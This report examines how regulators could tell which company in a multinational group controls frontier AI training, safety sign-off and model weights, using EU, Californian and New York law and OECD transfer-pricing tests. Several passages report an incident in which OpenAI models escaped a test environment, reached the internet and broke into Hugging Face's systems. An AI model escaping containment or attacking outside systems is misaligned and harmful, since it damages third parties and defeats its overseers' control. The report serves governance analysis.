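# Who controls frontier AI development inside a multinational group, and how regulators could tell

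## Three decisions and the companies that might take them

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Legally, each of these is a corporate group or part of one, though people speak of it as a single company. A group consists of a parent company and the subsidiaries it controls, and each is a separate legal person that owns property, signs contracts, employs staff and pays fines in its own name. California and the European Union now place safety duties on frontier developers, and officials enforcing those duties have to know which company in the group to write to, and in which country.

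OpenAI, for example, published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how it meets the new laws. Under the framework, OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. In the European Union, the responsible company is OpenAI Ireland Limited. It is the "provider", the EU AI Act's term for the person that places a model on the market under its own name, and its directors oversee the most serious risks "for EU purposes". Important changes to the framework go to those directors and to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit at the top of the group. Three legal persons therefore have some say over the safety of the same models. The framework identifies whoever trains the models and protects them from theft only as "OpenAI", a name all three share.

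### What there is to find

A regulator who wants to know who runs frontier AI development inside a multinational group needs to find out who makes three kinds of decision. Training decisions are the choices to start, fund, change or stop training a model. The safety sign-off is the decision that a model is safe enough to train further, use inside the company or release, and it includes the power to refuse. The third kind is about who may copy, move and run the model's weights, which are the numbers it learns in training. The weights are a very large computer file, and anyone who has a copy and the computers to run it can use the model, whatever anyone has signed.

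A model can do harm before release, so it isn't enough to look only at that decision. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's recent restructuring, traces the trouble back two months, to models that got onto the internet while OpenAI was still training them. The people who mattered in this case were those who could halt a training run or a test.

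The three decisions need not be made in the same company. A group's parent in California might approve the budget for each training run and give the order to start. A subsidiary in London might employ the safety researchers, with the head of that team signing off, while a subsidiary in Ireland holds the weights and sells access to European customers. This structure can arise without any intent to confuse. A company hires researchers where they want to live, and its European customers may prefer to sign a contract with a European firm. Staff in different countries can meet by video and send each other files.

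Some of this already happens. In a report it files under an EU law on online services, Anthropic names Anthropic Ireland, Limited as the provider of Claude.ai in the EU, although the parent is a Delaware corporation with its main office in San Francisco. According to Google (2026), a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases, while a separate council on artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most tasks) brings together senior managers from Google and directors of its parent, Alphabet.

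### Subsidiaries, branches and boards

A parent is a company with enough votes in another company, its subsidiary, to choose that company's directors. The subsidiary is a separate legal person, so its duties are normally its own, and an order against it does not automatically bind the parent.

A branch, unlike a subsidiary, has no legal personality of its own. It is the same company at a second address, perhaps in a second country. A visitor to a London research office could not tell by looking whether it was a British subsidiary of an American company or a branch of that company. The difference is large for a regulator, because a notice to a branch is a notice to the whole American company.

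A board of directors heads each company. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the usual arrangement, in which the board chooses and oversees the chief executive and other leaders, who hire and manage everyone else. Boards meet occasionally and do not watch training runs.

Safety decisions often belong to a job title or a committee rather than to any company's board. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, compared their published policies in November 2025; several have changed since. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decided whether to go ahead, and their decision then went to the board and to a trust. At OpenAI, the leadership could accept or reject the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group, overseen by a board committee. Meta left the choice to "a leadership team"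 whose membership the Institute could not establish, and xAI did not define how it made such decisions. One person can be an officer of several companies in a group, so knowing that the chief executive approved a model does not settle which company approved it.

### Four meanings of control

The word "control" covers at least four different things here, and a company may have one of them without the others.

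Owning shares is the most familiar form of control. In an ordinary company, shares bring votes, votes choose directors, and directors choose the chief executive, so whoever owns most of the shares usually controls the company. Frontier developers have separated ownership from control. When OpenAI finished its restructuring in October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, Microsoft held roughly 27% of the for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC, and the Foundation held 26%. Yet the Foundation alone appoints every director and can replace any of them at any time. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, describes a more unusual arrangement. A trust elects a majority of the directors, while a single share, which will belong to a company of the co-founders, carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters and no claim on profits.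 Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. An official who checked only ownership percentages would miss these arrangements.

Power can also rest on a contract or a formal undertaking, without ownership. The attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated, reviewed the restructuring and set conditions before allowing it. One condition, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), lets the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee halt the release of a model anywhere in OpenAI or the affiliates it controls, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Outside investors can hold contractual rights too. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*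 (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets. This gives Google a hold on the money that pays for training runs, though no vote on the runs themselves.

The evidence is mixed on whether OpenAI's committee takes the decision in practice. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no resistance. The campaign Not For Private Gain gives OpenAI credit for that, but also points out that the committee's members are part-time, that it can find no public sign of staff who support their oversight, and that every Foundation director except Kolter also sits on the board of the company the Foundation is meant to check.

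The Hugging Face incident illustrates the worry. OpenAI's responders connected suspicious activity to a particular test on 27 June 2026 and advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the models crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July. Nobody outside the company knows whether the committee heard about any of this at the time. If it did not, it could not have used its right to step in during those ten days, and the employees who chose to carry on were in control.

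The last meaning of control is the physical ability to shut down the machines or copy the model. Often the developer is not the only one with this ability. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing lists $417 billion in future leases of computers and infrastructure, which means that much of the machinery will belong to others. An owner who cuts off the machines can stop a run, but may not be able to use the model if its weights are encrypted. OpenAI encrypts its unreleased weights, requires more than one person to approve access, and logs each access. Under rules like these, only a handful of people can copy a model, and it is worth asking which company employs them and where they live.

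### What depends on the answer

First, who controls development determines who must comply. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should regulate large developers rather than particular models, since companies change more slowly than their models. Their sample wording covers any "individual or entity" that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. They mention that the target may sometimes be a closely related group of entities, but the sample does not define such a group. On a literal reading, a group with two subsidiaries that each spend $600 million a year would not be covered. A legislature could fix this by counting the whole group's spending, but it would still have to choose which member files the reports.

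Inspection raises a similar difficulty. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice, a set of commitments that fills in the detail of the AI Act's requirements, must record their main risk decisions and the reasons for them. According to the Future of Life Institute, they must also keep those records for at least ten years and give them to the EU's AI Office on request. That works well if the signatory also holds the records. But if an Irish subsidiary signs and the real discussion takes place in San Francisco, the AI Office may see only what the parent chooses to send, because an authority's power to search premises and compel witnesses generally ends at its own border.

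Fines also depend on the answer. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI risks penalties under the California law if it breaks its own framework, and OpenAI has named OpCo as the company responsible there. A fine on a subsidiary with few assets may have little effect on the group unless the law lets the authority pursue the parent.

The most urgent question is whose order would stop a training run or a release. In the summer of 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to limit the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners". It had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over their possible use in cyberattacks (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*). The government could do this because the companies that held the models were under its jurisdiction. A European authority with the same fears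 could have blocked sales in Europe, but it is much less clear whether it could have done anything about a training run in the United States.

### Why tax authorities ask a similar question

Tax authorities have dealt with a version of this problem for decades. Each country taxes the profit that companies make on its territory. Inside a group, the profit goes on paper to whichever company the group describes as doing the valuable work and bearing the risk of failure. So a group has a motive to describe a company in a low-tax country that way, even if the people who do the work and take the decisions are elsewhere.

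The mismatch can also arise by accident. *Don't Let Your IP Transfer Pricing Catch You Off Guard* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), by five KPMG advisers, describes a technology company that starts in Europe and keeps legal ownership of its software there while its leaders and much of its research move to the United States. Years later, a buyer or tax inspector notices that the legal owner no longer does the work that made the software valuable. Britain's tax authority reported £3.4 billion from inquiries of this general kind in 2024–25.

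The prices that companies in one group charge each other are called transfer prices. Setting them is a normal part of running an international group and need not involve tax avoidance, as the United Nations (2020) points out in its guidance for tax officials. But they determine which country the profit appears in. Suppose a British subsidiary spends £100 million on research, and a sister company in a country with a 5% tax rate owns the resulting software and earns £300 million from it. The group's profit is £200 million. If the owner pays the subsidiary its costs plus 10%, or £110 million, then £10 million of the profit falls in Britain and £190 million abroad. With British tax at 25%, the group pays £12 million in tax. If the owner pays £250 million for the same research and earns the same amount from customers, £150 million of the profit falls in Britain and the group pays £40 million in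 tax.

To choose between such prices, tax authorities use the arm's-length principle, which says that companies in a group should charge each other what independent companies would have agreed in the same circumstances. It is the core rule in the leading guidance on the subject, written by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. One reason for the rule, according to the guidance reproduced on the website TPGuidelines, is that it treats group members and independent firms roughly equally for tax. For a cargo of oil or a loan, an inspector can often find a market price to compare. This is harder for unique software, so the inspector has to ask what each company contributed. If the foreign owner chose the research projects, paid for them and could have absorbed the loss had they failed, £110 million may be a fair price for the researchers' work. If it only held the title while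 managers in Britain decided everything, an independent research firm would be unlikely to have accepted so little. The OECD's six-step test for working out which company controls a risk is the part of tax practice closest to the AI regulator's problem.

No published work appears to have applied these tax tests to the safety regulation of frontier AI, so applying them here is this reference's own analysis. The two tasks differ because tax authorities divide money after the event, while a safety regulator needs to know in advance who can halt a training run. Two countries can argue for years about a model trained long ago, settle on a 60/40 split, and correct a mistake with a refund. A regulator cannot split the decision to halt a run between two companies, and if it picks the wrong one, no later payment will undo a leak of the model's weights.

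## How AI laws name the responsible company

Lawmakers writing safety rules for frontier AI must decide, before anything goes wrong, which company in a group is responsible, and they have mostly chosen one that is easy to identify. In the European Union, it is the company that puts its name on the model. In California, it is the company that trained the model or started the training. Neither law requires officials to routinely find out who can stop a training run or refuse a release.

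### The provider in the EU

The EU AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, on the provider. Article 3(3) defines a provider as any person or body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. Placing on the market means making the model available in the EU for the first time. It doesn't matter where the provider is based or whether it charges. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the July 2026 amendments did not change the definition of a provider.

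An official can check most of this definition from the terms of service on a website, but "has developed" is harder to apply. Suppose a parent in California trains a model and its Irish subsidiary sells it in Europe under the Irish company's name. The Irish company had the model developed if its directors commissioned it, set its requirements and paid for it, but the phrase fits poorly if the parent would have trained exactly the same model without them. A strict reading would require the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, to find out who made the training decisions. However, the definition does not require that the provider could have stopped the training, and OpenAI names its Irish company as the provider.

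In July 2025 the European Commission (2025) issued guidelines on how it interprets the definition of provider. They do not bind courts, but they will guide enforcement, according to the Commission's web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. A company that develops a model and places it on the market is the provider. If company B develops a model on behalf of company A, and A places it on the market, A is the provider. If several organisations develop a model for a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator, but it may be the consortium itself. None of these examples concerns two companies in one group. By analogy with the consortium, a parent that coordinates its subsidiaries' work would be the provider, but the Commission does not draw that conclusion.

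Under the guidelines, a company that makes its model available to another company inside the EU is the model's provider, and the second company may be the provider of any product it builds with the model. If the handover takes place outside the EU and the product later goes on sale in the EU, the first company is still the model's provider unless it has clearly and unequivocally excluded the EU market. If it has, the company that built the product becomes the model's provider.

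Inside a group, either of two companies can count as the provider under these rules. If a Californian parent trains a model and hands it to an Irish subsidiary, the parent looks like the first company in a supply chain, and so like the provider. But if the contract says the subsidiary commissioned the model, the subsidiary is the provider. The parent chooses the subsidiary's directors, so it can have whichever contract it prefers. It could even try to exclude the EU market in a contract with its own European subsidiary, though officials would have good reason to doubt an exclusion that the whole group ignores. The Commission can still disagree with the contracts, because it insists on assessing each case separately.

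A company that modifies someone else's model can become the provider of a new one, as a rule of thumb when the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used for the original. It isn't always obvious who did the modifying. For example, a customer may send data to the developer, which adjusts the model on its own machines and never hands over the weights. In a footnote, the Commission suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor in such cases. This suggestion is less useful inside a group, because a subsidiary acting on the original provider's behalf doesn't count as a separate modifier.

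A provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a model on the market there. The representative has a written mandate to carry out the provider's duties and does not need any authority over the model. A group based in San Francisco can therefore either make its Irish subsidiary the provider or keep the parent as provider and make the subsidiary its representative. The Irish staff might do much the same paperwork either way, but if the subsidiary is only the representative, the legal duties rest on the parent, which is much closer to the training.

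The choice of provider also affects what access the AI Office can get. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* sets out the access that officials can demand to test a model. This may include the source code, the weights and the machines that host the model, and may exceed what the provider's own employees have. All these demands go to the provider. If that is an Irish company whose staff have never had access to the weights, it must get access from its parent, and on the face of the text, a parent that refuses has broken no duty of its own.

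In an emergency, the Commission can order a provider to keep a model off the market without first opening formal proceedings. Such an order would stop sales in Europe but not training in California, and the Act largely does not cover research, testing and development before release.

### One undertaking or one group

In 2026 the EU's lawmakers had to deal with corporate groups directly when they amended Article 75 of the AI Act. The article determines who supervises an AI system, meaning a finished product such as a chatbot, when it runs on a general-purpose model. The AI Office supervises the models, and national authorities supervise most systems. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the AI Office alone supervise a system if the same provider had developed both the system and its underlying model.

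Under that wording, a group could have split the model and the chatbot between two providers. If the American parent developed the model and an Irish subsidiary developed the chatbot, the chatbot would have been supervised by a national authority that did not supervise the model. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, both proposed wording to prevent this. Parliament wanted to cover providers in the same "group of undertakings", and the Council those in the "same undertaking". The law firm A&O Shearman lists this difference in its guide to the negotiations, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

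This was a minor point in the negotiations. The Council of the European Union's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) identifies only one real disagreement about the AI Office's powers over these systems: whether they should be exclusive. Parliament wanted to let national authorities step in where the AI Office did nothing. The final text, which the European Parliament (2026) adopted on 16 June, keeps the powers exclusive. A national authority can ask the AI Office to look into a case, and the AI Office has four months to say whether it will act.

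The law uses the Council's wording on corporate groups. The AI Office now supervises a system when one provider developed both the system and its model, or when they come from "providers forming part of the same undertaking". The preamble, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, cites coherence, effectiveness and the reach of such systems as reasons. It also includes deployers, the businesses that use a system, if they belong to the same undertaking as the provider. Other deployers stay under national supervision.

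"Group of undertakings" is a term from EU data protection law, where it means a controlling company and the companies it controls. "Undertaking" comes from competition law and means an economic unit, which may consist of several legal entities. To treat two companies as one undertaking, a competition authority has to show that one actually determines how the other behaves, or that a third company does so for both. Having the power to do so is not enough. On paper, then, the adopted wording sets a stricter test for control than Parliament's did.

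The difference between an undertaking and a corporate group nearly disappears for subsidiaries that a parent owns outright, because competition law presumes that the parent is in charge. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, a summary of the change by the digital-policy project CADE, uses the words "same corporate group". Looser ties are harder to classify. Microsoft, for example, owns part of OpenAI and builds products on its models, but it appoints none of OpenAI's directors, so the two are probably separate undertakings. A national authority would then supervise a Microsoft assistant that runs on an OpenAI model, while the AI Office supervised the model itself. The AI Office would also supervise the assistant if it were part of a very large search engine or online platform.

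Article 75 only allocates work between authorities. It does not make a parent answer for what its subsidiary does.

### Whose turnover sets the fine

The European Commission's *Article 101* reproduces the separate provision on fines for model providers. The maximum is 3% of the provider's "annual total worldwide turnover" or €15 million, whichever is higher. The article does not mention groups or undertakings, so it leaves unclear whether sales by the provider's parent and sister companies count.

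The maximum fine depends heavily on whose turnover counts. Suppose the provider is an Irish subsidiary with a turnover of €400 million, in a group that turns over €40 billion. Three per cent of the subsidiary's turnover is €12 million, so the higher €15 million figure applies. Three per cent of the group's turnover is €1.2 billion. On the narrow reading, which counts only the provider's turnover, making the subsidiary the provider cuts the group's maximum fine by a factor of 80.

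There is a good case for the larger figure. Article 101 requires fines to be dissuasive, and €15 million would hardly dissuade a group of that size. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice resolved a similar doubt in data protection law by holding that the maximum fine depends on the turnover of the whole undertaking. But the preamble to the data protection law expressly refers to competition law's meaning of "undertaking", and Article 101 doesn't contain the word. Article 99, which sets the fines for AI systems, does use it, so a company could argue that lawmakers left it out of Article 101 on purpose. The Commission has had the power to fine model providers only since 2 August 2026, so the courts have had little chance to settle the point.

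### California: who trained it, or started to

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), as published by the online law library Counsel Stack, defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it, directly or through other companies.

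Suppose a group's training subsidiary employs the engineers and runs the machines but sells nothing, while a sister company earns $10 billion a year selling access to the models. The subsidiary is a frontier developer because it has trained a frontier model, and its sister's revenue makes it a large one. The definition therefore stops the group from avoiding the "large" classification by keeping the revenue in another company, but the subsidiary it identifies may have no more power over the budget than a contractor would.

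If two subsidiaries each do half the training of a model that needs 1.6 × 10^26 operations, the finished model exceeds the threshold, but each subsidiary has used only 0.8 × 10^26. The definition of a frontier developer is based on the computing power that "the person" has used or intends to use for the model. It doesn't include affiliates' computing power, although the revenue test includes their revenue. Read literally, the definition covers neither subsidiary, so neither can be a large frontier developer, whatever the group earns.

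A group that splits a training run among subsidiaries to stay outside the definition must keep each company at or below 10^26 operations, so a run of 10^27 would need at least ten of them. A court might also treat the subsidiaries as instruments of their parent. And a parent that ordered the whole run has arguably initiated the training and intended to use all the computing power, even if it owns no computers. "Initiated" is therefore the most useful word in the definition for a regulator interested in control, because proving it means finding out who gave the order. Budget approvals, board minutes and the record of whose account launched the run would help. If one executive is an officer of both parent and subsidiary, this evidence may still not show which company the executive was acting for.

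The law is less helpful when another company in the group holds the weights. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a frontier developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so storage by another company isn't covered. A sister company that holds the weights and has trained nothing is an affiliate whose revenue counts toward the developer's total, but the definitions don't make it a frontier developer.

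### New York: a list of owners

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The law covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, and it uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as California, according to *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a guide from the insurance publisher IRMI. The amendment also brought New York's definition of a large frontier developer closer to California's by basing it on revenue instead of computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

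New York goes further than California by requiring ownership disclosure. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, as reproduced by Public.Law, a large frontier developer must have a current disclosure statement on file with a state office before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. The statement must give every name under which the developer does business and, according to the official text from the New York State Senate, its main address and each of its offices in the state. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately or closely held, the statement must also list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more.

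The developer has to renew the statement every two years, and sooner if any of this changes materially or the model's owner changes. The duty to report a new owner could be valuable, because New York would learn if a group moved legal title to a model from its American parent to a company abroad. But the group would not have to tell the state if it kept the title where it was and gave staff in another country the ability to copy the weights.

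The list of owners would also omit important facts about control. For OpenAI, it would show Microsoft and the Foundation with roughly equal stakes, but the list alone would not show that only the Foundation appoints directors. If the developer is a wholly owned subsidiary of a listed company, the duty still seems to apply because the subsidiary is closely held, but the list might show little more than the parent's name.

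### Rules that reach the whole group

Some laws avoid having to identify the responsible company within a group by treating the group as one company or by setting a fixed ownership share. The best-known European example is a competition case about price-fixing, *Akzo Nobel v Commission* (2009), in which the Court of Justice considered when a parent is responsible for its subsidiary's conduct. It held that if the parent owns all the subsidiary's shares, the authority may presume that the parent exercises "decisive influence" over it, meaning the power to determine its conduct. The parent can try to prove that the subsidiary made its own decisions, but this rarely succeeds.

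The authority can then also fine the parent, up to 10% of the whole undertaking's turnover. In a later case involving Goldman Sachs, the court extended the presumption of influence to an investor that held all the votes but not all the shares. If an investor holds fewer votes, the authority has to prove influence with evidence of how the companies worked together in practice. A dispute over the social network X depends on the same idea.

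The United States has tried using a fixed ownership percentage in its export controls. The Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign companies to which Americans may not send certain goods, such as advanced chips, without a licence. The restrictions did not previously cover a listed company's subsidiary unless it was also listed, so a company could avoid them by forming a new subsidiary. In September 2025 the department issued a rule extending the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by listed companies. The rule adds listed companies' stakes together, so it covers a firm owned 30% by one and 25% by another. The department suspended the rule that November as part of a trade truce with China. The suspension was due to run until 9 November 2026 but may have been extended.

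Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating large frontier AI developers instead of particular models. If a legislature adopted this proposal and counted the whole group's research spending, splitting a training run between two subsidiaries in California would no longer be a problem, because nobody would need to work out how much computing power each had used. Duties placed on a company can also cover work that isn't tied to a single model, such as guarding the weights or supervising the models that staff use internally.

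Such rules are attractive because they are simple and hard to avoid. An official needs the share register, not the minutes of every meeting. The group gains nothing by setting up another subsidiary, because the same rule covers the new company from the day the group forms it. The *Akzo* presumption also sensibly puts the burden of proof on the parent, which has the records that would show who decided what.

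Ownership can be a poor guide to control. Under a 50% test, OpenAI would have no controlling owner, and a test based on economic stakes would miss the Anthropic founders' special share, which carries votes but no profits. Any fixed threshold also gives investors a reason to stop just short of it, at 49%. Ownership rules can also catch a parent that owns all of a subsidiary but leaves it alone, and they require that parent to prove it does so.

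Rules that make the whole group answerable also don't establish whom an official should call or which company's staff to interview. Suppose an authority had heard on 28 June 2026 that OpenAI's models were attacking Hugging Face. Such a rule would have justified sending an order to any company in the group, but the authority would still have had to find the employees who could end the test. A statute would have to require those names separately, for instance by making the group identify the people who can halt a run and the company that employs them.

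## The OECD test for who controls a risk, applied to a training run

AI laws mostly identify the responsible company by something an outsider can see, such as the name on the product, whereas tax inspectors look inside the group. They read the contracts between its companies and then check whether each company's staff do what the contracts describe. This inquiry, called a functional analysis, covers what each company does, what assets it uses and what risks it bears. The OECD (2022) tells inspectors in its Transfer Pricing Guidelines to concentrate on what the companies actually do, including making decisions about strategy and risk. The economic importance of a company's tasks matters more than their number, so a subsidiary that runs a thousand experiments may still contribute less than the committee that chose which ones to fund.

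### How inspectors find out who decides

HMRC's *Intra-group funding*, a page of guidance from the British tax authority, sets out how caseworkers usually examine group finance companies. They start with the formal agreements, move on to less formal material such as emails, and look at how the companies behave, to test whether the companies actually do the work described in the contracts.

HMRC's *Annex A — examples of helpful supporting records and information* lists records that businesses should consider keeping. An organisation chart shows whom the head of a London team reports to, and HMRC also wants to know which country that manager's office is in. A delegation of authority sets out how much each manager may approve alone. If the limit in London is $5 million, somebody elsewhere must have approved a $2 billion training run. Committee papers list the voting members, and budgets and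 business cases show which options people considered. The list also includes a record of who did what when a serious risk materialised, which can be especially revealing because people in a crisis tend to turn to whoever can actually decide.

Inspectors also interview people, and HMRC prefers verbatim notes. *INTM485020*, a page of HMRC's manual for staff, suggests meeting key employees and reading their working papers. A group that reorganises usually issues new instructions about who does what, and the inspector has to find out whether people followed them, which they often did not. HMRC's *Profit Diversion Compliance Facility* (2019) reported that some groups had priced their transactions on facts that differed from what was actually happening. Some had misstated the facts from the start, and others had changed over the years.

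Job descriptions are weak evidence of who controls a risk. International Tax Review's *Analysing control over risk in relation to intangible assets* says that many organisations keep none or keep inaccurate ones, and recommends meeting notes, budgets and correspondence instead. Grant Thornton's *ATO finalises practical compliance guideline on migration of intangibles* explains that Australia's tax office also expects "stage gate" documents. These record decisions to let a research project pass from one phase to the next. The nearest equivalent at an AI developer would be the record of who allowed a training run to continue past each checkpoint.

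### The six steps

The OECD added a six-step analysis of risk to its Transfer Pricing Guidelines in 2017. Maini and Das, in *Developments in applying the TP risk allocation framework*, count 51 paragraphs on risk in that edition, up from six in the 2010 edition.

1. Name the economically significant risks, and be specific. "Research risk" is too vague.
2. Read the contracts to see which company has agreed to bear each risk. It must have agreed before anyone knew how things would turn out.
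3. Examine conduct: who takes the decisions about the risk, who does the daily work of reducing it, who gains or loses, and who could afford the loss.
4. Compare the contracts with the conduct. The company that bears the risk must control it and have the financial capacity to bear it.
5. If it fails either condition, reassign the risk to a company that meets both.
6. Price the transaction on that basis.

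A group may pay its research subsidiary the cost of its work plus a fixed margin, as if the subsidiary were a contractor that bore no risk. But how a company is paid does not determine which risks it bears. Under the Guidelines, an inspector must first find out who manages and controls the risks, and only then decide whether that kind of payment is suitable.

The January 2022 edition of the OECD Transfer Pricing Guidelines is still the base text. In June 2026 the OECD proposed changes to its chapter on services within a group. According to EY's *OECD releases Public Consultation Document on 'Revisions to Chapter VII'* (2026), the draft leaves the general principles unchanged, and mentions research and development as one such service and emails and internal approvals as useful evidence. Bloomberg Tax's *OECD Aims to Finalize New Intragroup Services Guidance by 2027* (2026) reports that the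 OECD hopes to finish by 2027. National courts apply their own law, however, and in the Cameco and Facebook disputes the courts respected the contracts.

### What counts as control

The OECD defines control over a risk as the capability to make two kinds of decision, "together with the actual performance of that decision-making function". The first is whether to "take on, lay off, or decline a risk-bearing opportunity", and the second is "whether and how to respond to the risks associated with the opportunity". The decision-makers need to have experience of the particular risk, understand how their choice will affect the business, and have access to the relevant information.

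A company can outsource the daily work of reducing a risk and still control the risk. The OECD gives the example of an investor who hires a fund manager. The manager picks investments every day, but the investor chose the manager, the sum and the level of risk, and can end the contract. In another example, company A hires a specialist, company B, to do part of its research. Company A chooses the kind of research, the objectives and the budget. Company B reports at agreed milestones, and each time company A decides whether to continue. Company A therefore controls the risk that the project fails, and company B controls only the risk that it does its own work badly.

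Under the OECD test, formally approving a decision that others have already made, for example by signing documents or holding a board meeting, does not count as control. Nor does setting general policy, such as how much risk the whole group will accept. HMRC's *INTM485025*, which explains how the British authority reads the six steps, adds that if a board sets wide limits, the managers who choose within them may control the risk. If the limits leave nothing to choose, the board took the decision when it set them. By this reasoning, a board that forbids the release of any model above a fixed score on a dangerous-capability test has made a decision about release. If the board instead adopts a policy of releasing models only when the risk is "acceptable", it has left the decision to whoever judges what is acceptable.

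HMRC also doubts that a lone director can control a group's whole development programme if that would mean taking complex decisions with little time to gather and assess the information. It wants inspectors to find the point at which a decision is actually made, even when many people contributed to it.

Several companies in a group may control the same risk. If the company that accepted the risk by contract controls it and can afford to bear it, the OECD's inquiry into who bears the risk ends at step four, even if a sister company controls it too. Otherwise, step five assigns the risk to the company, or group of companies, with the most control. HMRC finds no explicit minimum level of control in the Guidelines, so the contract can prevail even if the company that accepted the risk controls less of it than another member of the group. The other companies that control the risk are then entitled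 only to suitable payment for their part.

### Why owning the weights is not enough

A model's weights are an intangible, a valuable asset that is neither physical nor financial. For intangibles, inspectors break the functional analysis down into five kinds of work, known as DEMPE: development, enhancement, maintenance, protection and exploitation. Training a model is development, further training to improve it is enhancement, fixing faults is maintenance, guarding the weights is protection, and selling access is exploitation. Inspectors find out which companies perform, control and fund each kind of work, and which bear the risks.

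The legal owner may collect the customers' money first, but it has to pay the other companies for what they contributed. If it only holds the title, it keeps no more than a fee for doing so. A company that only pays for research should expect to earn less than one that pays for it and controls it, and one that also does the research should expect to earn more still. The OECD gives particular weight to a few functions, including designing research programmes, setting their priorities, controlling budgets and deciding how to defend the asset.

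Where neither law nor contract identifies an owner, the OECD treats as owner the group member that controls decisions about exploiting the asset and has "the practical capacity to restrict others from using the intangible". Anyone with a copy of a trained model can run it, so a safety regulator would want to know who has this kind of control in every case, even when there is a legal owner.

DEMPE work and control over risk overlap but are not the same. Renewing a patent protects an asset, for example, but HMRC regards it as routine mitigation rather than control. HMRC also rejects treating ownership of an intangible as a single risk, so a company that watches for infringements worldwide does not thereby control the risk that the next product fails. The United States has not formally adopted DEMPE in its regulations, but *Don't Let Your IP Transfer Pricing Catch You Off Guard*, by KPMG advisers,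 reports that the US tax authority increasingly applies similar principles in audits.

### A $2 billion training run

This group is invented, and the application to AI safety is this report's own analysis. A parent in San Francisco sets the budgets. A London company employs 900 researchers, an Irish company with 12 staff owns the weights, and a Norwegian company runs the computers. The London company's arrangement broadly resembles a real one, DeepMind's contract research for Google.

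The group's next training run will cost $2 billion, of which $500 million is for the researchers and $1.5 billion for the computers. On paper, the Irish company commissions the run. It pays London its costs plus 8%, or $540 million, and Norway its costs plus 4%, or $1.56 billion. If the model is worthless, the Irish company loses $2.1 billion, while London still makes $40 million and Norway $60 million. The Irish company earns several billion dollars a year from earlier models, so it could survive the loss.

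At step one, the inspector identifies three risks. The run may fail, producing a model no better than the last one. The model may prove dangerous after release, exposing the group to claims, fines and a forced withdrawal. Somebody may steal the weights. HMRC would split the first risk further if one team controlled the data and another the hardware, but here the same people control both. At step two, the inspector finds that the contracts assign all three risks to the Irish company.

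In step three, which takes the longest, the inspector learns that a committee of the parent's executives chose the size of the run and set the budget. The committee reads the results every two weeks and decides whether to continue. Engineers in London can pause the run for a day to repair a fault. The Irish board met once, for forty minutes, and approved a paper written in California.

A panel of five decides by majority whether a model is safe enough to release. Three members are safety researchers employed in London, two work for the parent, and none are from the Irish company. The panel has delayed two models in three years. The parent's chief executive can overrule it but has never done so.

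The Irish company does do real security work. Five of its 12 staff are security specialists. They write the rules for copying the weights, approve each request and audit the Norwegian site, and last year they made the site replace a contractor. The parent's security team can also withdraw anyone's access, and has done so twice.

| Risk | Who can decide | Who does decide | Who bears the loss under the contracts | Who bears it after steps four and five |
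|---|---|---|---|---|
| The run fails | Parent; London can pause for a day | Parent's committee | Irish company | Parent |
| The model proves dangerous | Release panel; parent's chief executive can overrule it | Release panel, with three London votes out of five | Irish company | London, or the parent if London cannot afford it |
| The weights are stolen | Irish company and parent; Norwegian staff could disconnect the machines | Irish security team, sometimes the parent's | Irish company | Irish company |

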